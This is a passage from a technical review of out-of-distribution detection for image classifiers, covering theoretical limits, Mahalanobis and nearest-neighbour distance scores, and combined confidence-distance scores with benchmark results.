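The theorem also doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixels outside the valid range, but when the researchers forced those pixels back into it, at least 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

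Ordinary OOD images were less of a problem. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. The last two values are too high for images with no correct label, but the AUROC was still about 0.85 on both OOD sets. The proof shows that confidently misclassified inputs exist, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur in deployment.

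The theory gives a reason to add a distance score. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the gap between two logits can grow without limit only if the features do too. Because the training features are bounded, the input must then end up far from them in feature space. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the training data, radial basis function networks give every class nearly the same probability, because their logits depend on the distances to the training examples.

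### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that training rewards a classifier for learning features that separate its own classes, but not for learning features that would only help it recognise something else. An OOD input may therefore produce the same features as a known class, even if a person would never confuse the two. No distance score in that feature space can then flag the input, and neither can a confidence score, because the network computes its logits from those features.

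Li and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks. One, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled many photographs of dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for those photographs had the same spread as for real trucks. Another, mentioned earlier, classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, which explains why Mahalanobis distance performed near chance.

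Even when the features do differ, a confidence score measures only whether the label is uncertain, and a distance score measures only whether the features are far from those of the training data. The developer wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues gave examples where the answer to that question differs from the answers the scores give.

Confidence scores can be low for ID inputs and high for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable, and networks are less certain about them. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often very confident about pictures of striped textures, and the scores performed close to chance on them. Across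 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

The main problem for distance scores is that most features are irrelevant to telling OOD inputs from familiar ones. A distance adds up differences in every direction of feature space, so variation in the irrelevant directions can hide differences in the useful ones. When Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, chosen using the OOD data, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because the best directions depend on the OOD data. On one network, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

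### How irreducible the errors are

To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of several ImageNet networks. Unlike any real detector, this linear classifier learned from the features of both ID and OOD images, and it was then tested on new images. They called its remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% for the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale image data, which means the oracle ranked more than one in 20 ID-OOD pairs the wrong way round.

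The 5% is an estimate of how hard the problem is, not a proven limit on distance scores, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for it. The oracle is linear and uses only the last layer's features. A detector with a curved boundary, such as Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance, might separate more of the images. Earlier layers may also contain information that the last layer has lost.

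Li and colleagues also argue that the popular remedies don't remove the problem. Part of their argument about combined scores is conclusive. Two inputs with identical features also have identical logits, so any formula that uses only features and logits gives both inputs the same score. Combining confidence with a distance computed from the same layer therefore can't catch every OOD input.

A combination can still help, because the two scores use the features differently and one can catch an input that the other misses. In Li and colleagues' own test, adding the softmax score to Mahalanobis distance beat either score alone on textures for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. They also found a large gap between the best existing score and the oracle. Where there is such a gap, the features contain information that a better score could partly recover.

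Larger models and more data reduced the oracle's error, but slowly. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, improved detection sharply but barely changed accuracy on the ID classes. Broader training data can therefore supply the missing information, but it helps little with OOD inputs that nobody thought to include.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy by more than ten percent on images of known classes in a changed style. They also tried adding an explicit "other" class. A network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.

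*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that extra training can achieve more than these examples imply. It used a network that identifies apple leaf diseases, with 1,600 photographs of unrelated objects as outliers. The first two rows of the table show post-hoc confidence scores, and the others show scores after further training.

| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | Accuracy on leaves |
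|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 93.4% |
| Energy | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 93.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 93.6% |
| Energy with fine-tuning on outliers | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 92.3% |

The post-hoc scores were near or below chance on cars and flowers. Although the network had first trained on ImageNet, fine-tuning on leaves rewarded only features that separate the leaf classes, so the result is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument. Training with a modest set of outliers fixed most of the problem with little loss of accuracy. An explicit "other" class trained on these outliers gave an AUROC of at least 0.999 on all three datasets, but outlier exposure alone still left an FPR95 of 85% on flowers. The evaluation measured accuracy only on ordinary leaf photographs, so it did not test for the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues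 found under changes of style.

### When detection is learnable at all

Fang, Li and colleagues studied the more general question of whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) covers classification error, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the results to the AUROC.

Their definition of "learnable" is demanding. As the number of ID examples grows, a single algorithm trained only on those examples must get as close as desired to the best available rule. It must do so for every pair of ID and OOD distributions that could occur, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pair.

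If every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions is possible, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions overlap in some pairs. Suppose that young goats weigh 6 kg, like the dogs in the earlier example. If these goats are rare, the best rule accepts 6 kg animals, and if they outnumber the dogs, the best rule rejects them. The training data contain no goats, so a detector can't learn from them which case applies. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common the goats are, but no single ranking of weights maximizes it in every case. The best ranking puts 4 kg at the bottom if all OOD animals weigh 4 kg, and 6 kg at the bottom if they all weigh 6 kg.

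Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution inputs, detection can be unlearnable when the algorithm chooses from a set of rules with finite VC dimension. VC dimension is a standard measure of flexibility. It is normally finite for neural networks of a fixed size, which is enough to make ordinary classification learnable. Fang and colleagues also showed that for fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR images. With a single ID class, detection would be learnable only if the available rules included almost every way of dividing those images into accepted and rejected.

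Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. They showed that detection is not always learnable even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, the rules are unrestricted, and the amount of data needed can vary from one distribution to another. The rough reason is that an OOD input can sit in any tiny gap between the ID examples, so an algorithm can avoid accepting it only by rejecting everything it hasn't seen, including most new ID inputs. If 10% of inputs are OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error below 9% for all such pairs of distributions, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

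Detection is easier if there is a known minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs, which is how both groups define far-OOD detection. For example, if no OOD animal weighs within 3 kg of any possible cat or dog, a rule that accepts everything within 3 kg of a training example never accepts an OOD animal. It may reject some unusual cats and dogs, but fewer as the training set grows. This rule is a nearest-neighbour distance score with a fixed threshold. Fang and colleagues proved that an existing nearest-neighbour detector also succeeds with enough data if such a gap exists, the inputs are bounded and the ID classes are learnable.

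Collecting enough data may still be unrealistic. As with the trust score, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, unless the data occupy only a few of them.

Fang and colleagues called it an open question whether near-OOD inputs can be detected, since there may be no gap between the distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri gave a partial answer by assuming that the distributions don't overlap and that the probability density of one changes smoothly, with a known limit on how fast. Little of that distribution can then lie close to the border with the other, which makes detection learnable again.

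### What the impossibility results leave open

These theorems are weak evidence against post-hoc detectors in particular. They apply equally to a network trained from scratch for detection, as long as it sees no OOD examples, so they give no reason to expect a verifier or a distance score to avoid the same limits. Fang and colleagues presented some of their results as support for the softmax, ODIN and energy scores, because detectors built on these scores can meet the conditions for success. That support is also limited, because the results show only that some algorithm could choose suitable network weights, not that ordinary classifier training does so.

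The theorems also concern the worst case. They show that for any algorithm there is a pair of distributions on which it does badly, but they don't predict its AUROC on a particular pair, such as CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Garov and Chaudhuri suggested that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties and because typical inputs are easier than the worst ones. Their explanation doesn't help a developer who has to handle a rare input on which a mistake would be serious, since a detector with a good average score can still fail on that input.

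Li and colleagues' argument leaves a different opening, because it concerns the features of one classifier. Another network may have kept the missing information. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, studied classifiers whose training data all come from one domain, such as X-rays. They described training as the minimisation of

$$L = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ the features, $y$ the label and $I$ the mutual information between two quantities, as in the verifier's penalty. The first term penalises all the information that the features keep, and the second rewards information about the label. The fact that an image is an X-ray is the same for every training example and doesn't help with the diagnosis. Keeping it therefore costs something and earns nothing, and the best solution discards it completely.

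Real networks don't compress their inputs this thoroughly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of medical images, a network trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits. That is poor for such an easy test, but random guessing would accept 95%, so the network must have kept some information about the domain.

Yang and colleagues also used nearest-neighbour distance in the features of DINOv2, without fine-tuning it on the narrow domain. The FPR95 was 0.9% for images from other domains but 79.7% for new classes within the same domain. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the domain did worse on other domains, at 38.9%, but better on new classes, at 61.8%. They therefore proposed a two-stage detector that first rejects images far from the training data in DINOv2's feature space, then applies an ordinary detector to the classifier's features. This leaves the classifier unchanged but requires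 running a second large network.

### Predictions for combined scores

The arguments about confidence and distance lead to testable predictions. The table covers the case where both scores come from the last layer of the same network.

| Input | Confidence score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| OOD, far beyond the cluster of a known class | accepts | flags |
| OOD, between two classes but close to both | flags | accepts |
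| ID, with several reasonable labels | flags | accepts |
| OOD, inside the cluster of a known class | accepts | accepts |

Distance should add the most in the first row, which includes the goat and the scaled-up noise. In the second row, confidence should improve on distance. But the third row shows the same pattern as the second, so a combined score can't catch every OOD input between two classes without also rejecting some ambiguous ID inputs. In the last row both scores fail, and changing their weights in the combined score makes no difference.

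Adding a distance measure should therefore help more with far-OOD inputs than with near-OOD ones, which more often resemble a known class. Even the far-OOD gain isn't certain, because irrelevant features can mask a real difference. The gain should be larger when the distance comes from a network with broader training, since that network is less likely to miss the same differences as the classifier. If the frozen features don't encode the difference, every score computed from them should perform at chance.

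## Distance from the training data as a detector: methods and experiments

Distance scores rest on the assumption that an input is unfamiliar if its features lie far from those of the training examples. The three main versions differ in how they describe the region the training data occupy. All three are post-hoc detectors, and unlike the trust score, they preserve how far an input is from the training data.

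### The Mahalanobis score

As described earlier, Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for their spread. Lee and colleagues compute the score in four steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the features $f(x_i)$ of each one.
2. Average the features within each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from each example the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix from all $N$ examples:

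$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

4. For a new input $x$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest. Its negative is the score:

$$M(x) = -\min_c\ \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose a network has only two features. Four training cats lie at (0, 1), (4, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and four dogs at (8, 1), (12, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 2). The class means are (2, 1) and (10, 1). Around those means, the first feature has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ therefore divides each squared difference by the variance of its feature.

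Suppose a new input is at (4, 3). Its squared distance is $2^2/2 + 2^2/0.5 = 10$ to the cats and $6^2/2 + 2^2/0.5 = 26$ to the dogs. The score is the negative of the smaller distance, −10. The new input looks unusual because each of the eight training examples has a squared distance of only 2 from its own class mean. The second feature contributes 8 of the 10 because the training data vary little along it.

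The score assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified this by pointing out that such clouds would give class probabilities the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. But other distributions produce the same form, so the features need not be Gaussian. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. This shows that the classes are well separated, but it is little evidence of the clouds' shape.

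### Relative Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtracted a second distance from the first:

$$\text{RMD}_c(x) = \text{MD}_c(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)$$

Here $\text{MD}_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $\text{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. The detector again keeps the smallest value over the classes. If an input is unusual in a way unrelated to the differences between classes, both distances grow and the subtraction removes the effect. The score therefore relies on new classes differing from the known ones along the same directions that separate the known ones from each other.

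The third version drops the Gaussian clouds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) divides each feature vector by its length and scores a new input by its distance to the $k$-th nearest training example, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet. This score makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it assumes that a given distance means the same thing everywhere in feature space. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding the score matches an estimate of the best possible rule if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID data are rare. Real OOD inputs are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and near-OOD inputs gather close to the known classes.

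The scores can give conflicting results even in the two-feature example. The next table compares the new input with the training cat at (4, 1). The nearest-neighbour distance uses $k = 2$ and does not count the cat as its own neighbour.

| Distance | New input at (4, 3) | Training cat at (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (squared) | 10 | 2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Second-nearest neighbour, original features | 2.24 | 2.24 |
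| Second-nearest neighbour, features divided by their length | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Mahalanobis distance flags the new input. Relative Mahalanobis distance does not, because the input is unusual only in the second feature, and cats and dogs have the same average on that feature. The nearest-neighbour result depends on whether each feature vector is first divided by its length.

### The founding experiments

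Lee and colleagues got the strong results described earlier by adding two steps to the four above. They changed the pixels of each image slightly to reduce its distance, much as ODIN does to raise the softmax probability, and they summed the distances from several layers using learned weights. They measured the contribution of each addition on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD data.

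| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 68% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 0.939 | 45% |
| With pixel changes | 0.983 | 8% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 9% |
| With both | 0.991 | 4% |

The plain distance did better than the plain softmax score but clearly worse than ODIN. Many later papers test the plain version under the name "Mahalanobis distance", which partly explains why their results are much weaker. The full version also benefited from the tuning on OOD images discussed earlier.

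Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance and several confidence scores, without using any OOD examples. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, FPR95 averaged over five far-OOD datasets was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for both Mahalanobis distance and energy. On ImageNet, the result varied much more between datasets. The table shows the FPR95 for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

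| Score | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (confidence) | 56% | 59% | 65% | 54% | 58% |
| Mahalanobis (distance) | 97% | 99% | 98% | 56% | 87% |
| Nearest neighbour (distance) | 60% | 69% | 78% | 11% | 55% |

Nearest-neighbour distance had a slightly better average FPR95 than energy, but only because it did well on textures. It was worse than energy on the other three datasets, and its average AUROC was lower (0.844 against 0.862).

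The paper's main reported improvement comes from a ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues retrained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. On this network, nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 38% and Mahalanobis distance 63%, a gap of about 25 points. The paper also reports an 18-point lead over ODIN, the best of the other methods, but ODIN ran on the ordinary network, so that comparison mixes the effect of the score with the effect of retraining.

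In this test, searching a million stored training images was fast enough for practical use. The search raised the time per image from about 7 to 10 milliseconds, and keeping only a random 1% of the training images removed the delay with almost no change in the FPR95.

The most favourable early evidence for Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD images came from large pretrained models. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Their best network combined a ResNet with a Vision Transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. It reached an AUROC of 0.962 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.921 with the softmax probability. The previous best result was about 0.85, so more than half of the improvement came from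 the network rather than from the distance score. One of the researchers did a slightly easier version of the task by hand and scored about 0.96.

Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax probability on all five architectures that Fort and colleagues tested, whichever of the two datasets was treated as out-of-distribution. Its lead in AUROC ranged from less than 0.01 to almost 0.1. The pretraining data included most everyday objects, so the network that supplied the features had probably been trained on the CIFAR-10 classes, even though they were new to the fine-tuned classifier. This fits the argument in the previous section that broader training can preserve information that a narrow classifier would discard.

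### Why distance scores fail

**Too little data for the covariance matrix.** With 2,000 features, the covariance matrix has about two million separate entries to estimate. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated the effect with Gaussian data. They drew training and test points from the same distribution, but the test points were much farther from the fitted model than the training points. The model had fit random variation in the training sample, so ordinary new points looked like outliers.

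Another simulation used two ID classes with 1,000 training points each and 2,000 dimensions. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5, while the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 0.8. With ten times as many training points, Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well. Outliers far enough away also remained easy to detect despite the bad estimate. This may be why Lee and colleagues found that their detector still worked well when they trained it on fewer images.

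The simulation is an extreme case, with as many dimensions as training points. ImageNet has a million images for estimating the shared covariance of about 2,000 features, so a shortage of data can't explain why Mahalanobis distance did far worse there than on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues blamed the Gaussian assumption, which is harder to satisfy with 1,000 varied classes. They tested the features and rejected normality for every class. With enough examples, though, such a test rejects normality even when the features deviate from it only slightly, so the result doesn't show how much the deviation harms detection.

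Variation in irrelevant directions can hide a useful difference. Each direction adds about 1 on average to an ID input's squared Mahalanobis distance, so with 1,000 directions the total is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Suppose an OOD input deviates by five standard deviations in one direction and is ordinary in all the others. That adds 25 to the total, which random variation easily hides. The AUROC would be only about 0.65, even though that direction alone would separate the inputs almost perfectly.

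Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images were farther from the training data than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but not in the rest. The other directions still contributed a large part of the total distance. Subtracting the background distance cancelled most of their contribution and raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. In a similar test, the softmax probability reached 0.801, well above the original distance score but slightly below the corrected one.

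The benefit of relative Mahalanobis distance depends on the network. On a Vision Transformer pretrained but not fine-tuned, it raised the AUROC on the same pair of datasets from 0.672 to 0.799. After fine-tuning, plain Mahalanobis distance was slightly better, at 0.944 against 0.931. Ren and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, which leaves little for the relative version to correct.

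More training can also make plain Mahalanobis distance a worse detector. In a test on bacterial DNA sequences, the classifier's accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between early and late training, while the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance improved along with accuracy and ended at 0.69.

**The length of the feature vector.** ID images tend to produce longer feature vectors than OOD images. Two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions, so an ID image may be farther from its neighbours than an OOD image is. On their retrained ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues found that dividing each vector by its length lowered the FPR95 by 61 points, to 38%. Without this step, the detector must have accepted nearly every OOD image. In principle, dividing by length could also hide some OOD inputs, because a vector ten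 times as long as any in the training data gets a small distance if it points in a similar direction to the training vectors. This is one way a distance score could miss the scaled-up inputs of the previous section.

**Misleading training examples.** In high-dimensional data, a few points often become near neighbours of a large share of the others, an effect called hubness. A hub in the training data can make an OOD input look familiar. The closest experiment, in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), examined a related problem, training examples with extreme feature values. These were closer on average to near-OOD images than to ID images, the opposite of what a distance score needs. Liu and colleagues did not count how often each example appeared as a neighbour, so their results support the general concern about misleading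 training examples more than the specific concern about hubs.

Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers because they found that earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last layer did. However, the results depend on how the layers are weighted. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compiled benchmark results in which the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.46 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, below both chance and the single-layer version's 0.59.

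Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested how the choice of layers affects their own distance score. For a CIFAR-100 network, adding the last two convolutional layers to the final features raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.835 to 0.880 but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.796 to 0.775, so no single choice of layers is best for both kinds of OOD input. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, which differ between photographs and handwritten digits but not between two sets of everyday photographs.

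### Near-OOD photographs and synthetic noise

A distance score that works well on difficult photographs can still fail on images that no person would confuse with the training data. Müller and Hein (*How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, 2024) tested 296 Vision Transformers trained to classify ImageNet. They compared scores that use the features, mainly Mahalanobis distance and its relative version, with scores that use only the logits, of which the maximum logit did best. They tested near-OOD detection on NINCO, a set of photographs checked by hand to exclude ImageNet classes, and added several kinds of synthetic noise as a simple test that any good detector should pass.

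For the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of roughly 45% to 60% on NINCO and close to 0% on noise. Mahalanobis distance did better on NINCO, where the best networks were below 30%. On noise, its results depended on the fine-tuning learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. Most networks had an FPR95 of about 0% at a rate of 0.01, but none got below 30% at 0.03, and many were much worse.

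A network's accuracy did not predict this failure. Some of the networks that failed on noise were among the most accurate in the collection, labeling over 84% of ImageNet images correctly, while some with 79% accuracy rejected almost all the noise. A developer who chose a network by its accuracy and its results on photographs could easily choose one that accepts noise.

The type of pretraining mattered even more. On the networks that had started from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, Mahalanobis distance often had an FPR95 above 90%, and the maximum logit was the best method. Müller and Hein suspected that CLIP arranges its feature space by the angle between vectors, which suits Mahalanobis distance poorly.

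These results conflict with the prediction that distance should help most with far-OOD inputs. The prediction holds for inputs far from the training data in feature space, but an image can look nothing like a photograph and still produce features typical of the training data. The noise that passed the Mahalanobis detector must have produced such features, at least by that detector's measure of distance.

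### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues repaired the stored training data without changing the score. For each feature, their method computes the mean over the training set and sets a boundary on either side so that most values fall between the two. It then clips values outside this range to the nearest boundary. ReAct, by contrast, clips the activations of new inputs. The repair adds only a few seconds to the whole test and needs no retraining.

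On an ImageNet network, the repair lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance on iNaturalist by 5.65 points, from 30.4% to about 24.8%. Energy, a simple confidence score, still did better on the same network and dataset, at 20.9%. On textures, where nearest-neighbour distance was already much better than energy, the repair kept or slightly improved the result. The paper's best overall figures come from applying the repair to a score that also uses the classifier's confidence, so they don't measure how well distance works alone.

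Yahiaoui and colleagues compare each input with boxes instead of with its nearest training examples. Their method groups the training examples of each class into clusters, and each cluster's box records the smallest and largest value of every monitored feature. For a new input, the method counts how many features fall outside each box of the predicted class and uses the lowest count as the score. If a cluster of cats has values from 2 to 5 on one feature and from 0 to 1 on another, an input at 6 and 0.5 falls outside one range and gets a count of 1. With the default settings, the method stores about 700 boxes for CIFAR-10, while nearest-neighbour distance normally stores 50,000 feature vectors.

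On ResNet classifiers, the boxes detected far-OOD images better than nearest neighbours did on three of four benchmarks. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.880. On near-OOD images, the boxes were clearly better only on ImageNet (0.755 against 0.711), and they were worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. Much of the improvement on the CIFAR datasets came from the extra layers. With only the final features, the boxes scored 0.835 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, slightly better than nearest neighbours, and were slightly worse on CIFAR-10. The gains on near-OOD images were larger with transformers. On a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.820 for the boxes and 0.741 for nearest neighbours. Another variant weights the boxes by the class probabilities, which makes it a combined score.

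*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also improves the Mahalanobis distance score, by replacing its fixed covariance matrix with a dynamically adjusted one. On near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798. It lowered the FPR95 from 73% to 62%, which means the detector still accepts more than three in five OOD images at the usual threshold. The size of the gain suggests that much of the plain score's weakness comes from its covariance matrix.

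### When distance beats confidence

Whether distance detects OOD data better than a confidence score depends partly on which score is used. *Back to the Basics* (Kuan and Mueller, 2022) compared nearest-neighbour distance with the maximum softmax probability and with entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Distance did better in all 12 comparisons, which covered two networks and six pairs of datasets, but the margin varied widely. For a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.945 for distance and 0.740 for entropy. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, distance led by less than 0.005 on both networks. The paper did not test the energy score or the maximum logit.

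Yahiaoui and colleagues compiled results that include a stronger baseline, SCALE, which adjusts the activations similarly to ASH before computing a confidence score. Each cell gives the far-OOD AUROC followed by the near-OOD AUROC, all for ResNet classifiers.

| Score | Kind | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | confidence | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.76 |
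| SCALE | confidence | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis | distance | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.55 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | distance | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbour | distance | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
| Bounding boxes | distance | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.76 |

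Nearest-neighbour distance beats the softmax probability on far-OOD images in all four columns. On near-OOD images it wins only on CIFAR-10, roughly ties on CIFAR-100 and loses on both versions of ImageNet. The theory predicted this pattern. It beats SCALE on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on ImageNet for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, so distance scores are not better in general. Plain Mahalanobis distance loses to the softmax probability in every column.

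The ranking changes again on transformers. Plain Mahalanobis distance had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.55 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, but 0.79 on a Vision Transformer trained on the same classes, where the softmax probability reached 0.74. ASH dropped almost to chance on the Vision Transformer, so a confidence score that works best on one architecture may fail on another. Yahiaoui and colleagues had no results for SCALE on transformers.

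Distance alone is therefore a better choice than the plain softmax probability for far-OOD images. It is also the better choice for near-OOD images when the features come from a transformer with broad, labelled pretraining and careful fine-tuning. On ImageNet ResNets, the best adjusted confidence scores are stronger than distance alone. Among distance scores, nearest-neighbour distance with normalised features is safer than plain Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet, while the Mahalanobis scores often do better on transformers. Müller and Hein's results show that developers should also test a detector on noise before relying on it, even if the network has excellent results on photographs.

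## Combining distance with confidence: methods and measured gains

A combined score can beat both of its parts only if they fail on different inputs. Confidence and distance use different scales, so a developer usually standardises each score before adding them, by subtracting its average over ID inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of −2 then means that an input looks two standard deviations less familiar than the average ID input.

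### When a second score helps and when it does harm

Suppose a detector for the cat-and-dog classifier standardises both scores and reverses the sign of the distance, so that a high value always means "familiar". If the scores of ID photographs follow a normal distribution, a threshold of −1.64 on either score accepts 95% of the photographs. If the two scores are also uncorrelated, a threshold of −2.33 on their sum accepts the same percentage.

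| Photograph | Confidence | Nearness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat (ID) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog half hidden by a sofa (ID) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Aeroplane (OOD) | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Fox (OOD) | −4 | 1 | −3 |

Confidence alone accepts the aeroplane, and distance alone accepts the fox. The sum rejects both and still accepts the two ID photographs.

Adding the scores can also make the detector miss an out-of-distribution input that confidence alone would catch. A wolf with a confidence of −2 and a nearness of 1 falls below the confidence threshold, but its sum is −1, so the combined detector accepts it.

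Whether adding the two scores helps depends on how good the second score is and how strongly it correlates with the first. If the average OOD input scores two standard deviations below the average ID input on confidence, with the same spread, confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.92.

| Second score added to confidence | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|
| Equally good, uncorrelated | 0.98 |
| Equally good, correlation of 0.75 | 0.93 |
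| Equally good, perfectly correlated | 0.92 |
| Pure noise, uncorrelated | 0.84 |

Under these assumptions, adding an uncorrelated second score helps only if its AUROC is above about 0.72. Giving the weaker score a smaller weight would reduce any loss in AUROC, but the right weight depends on the OOD inputs, which the developer usually doesn't have.

### Four combination rules

The output layer discards part of the information in the features. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits, so its features can vary in more than a thousand directions without changing any logit. No confidence score can detect that variation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, recover some of this information with a method called virtual-logit matching. They find the directions in which the training features vary most and remove the part of a new input's features that lies along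 them. The length of the remainder, the residual $r$, is a distance score, because it measures how far the input lies from the region that the training data mostly occupy. They then treat it as the logit of an imaginary extra class:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\|r\|}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha\|r\|}}$$

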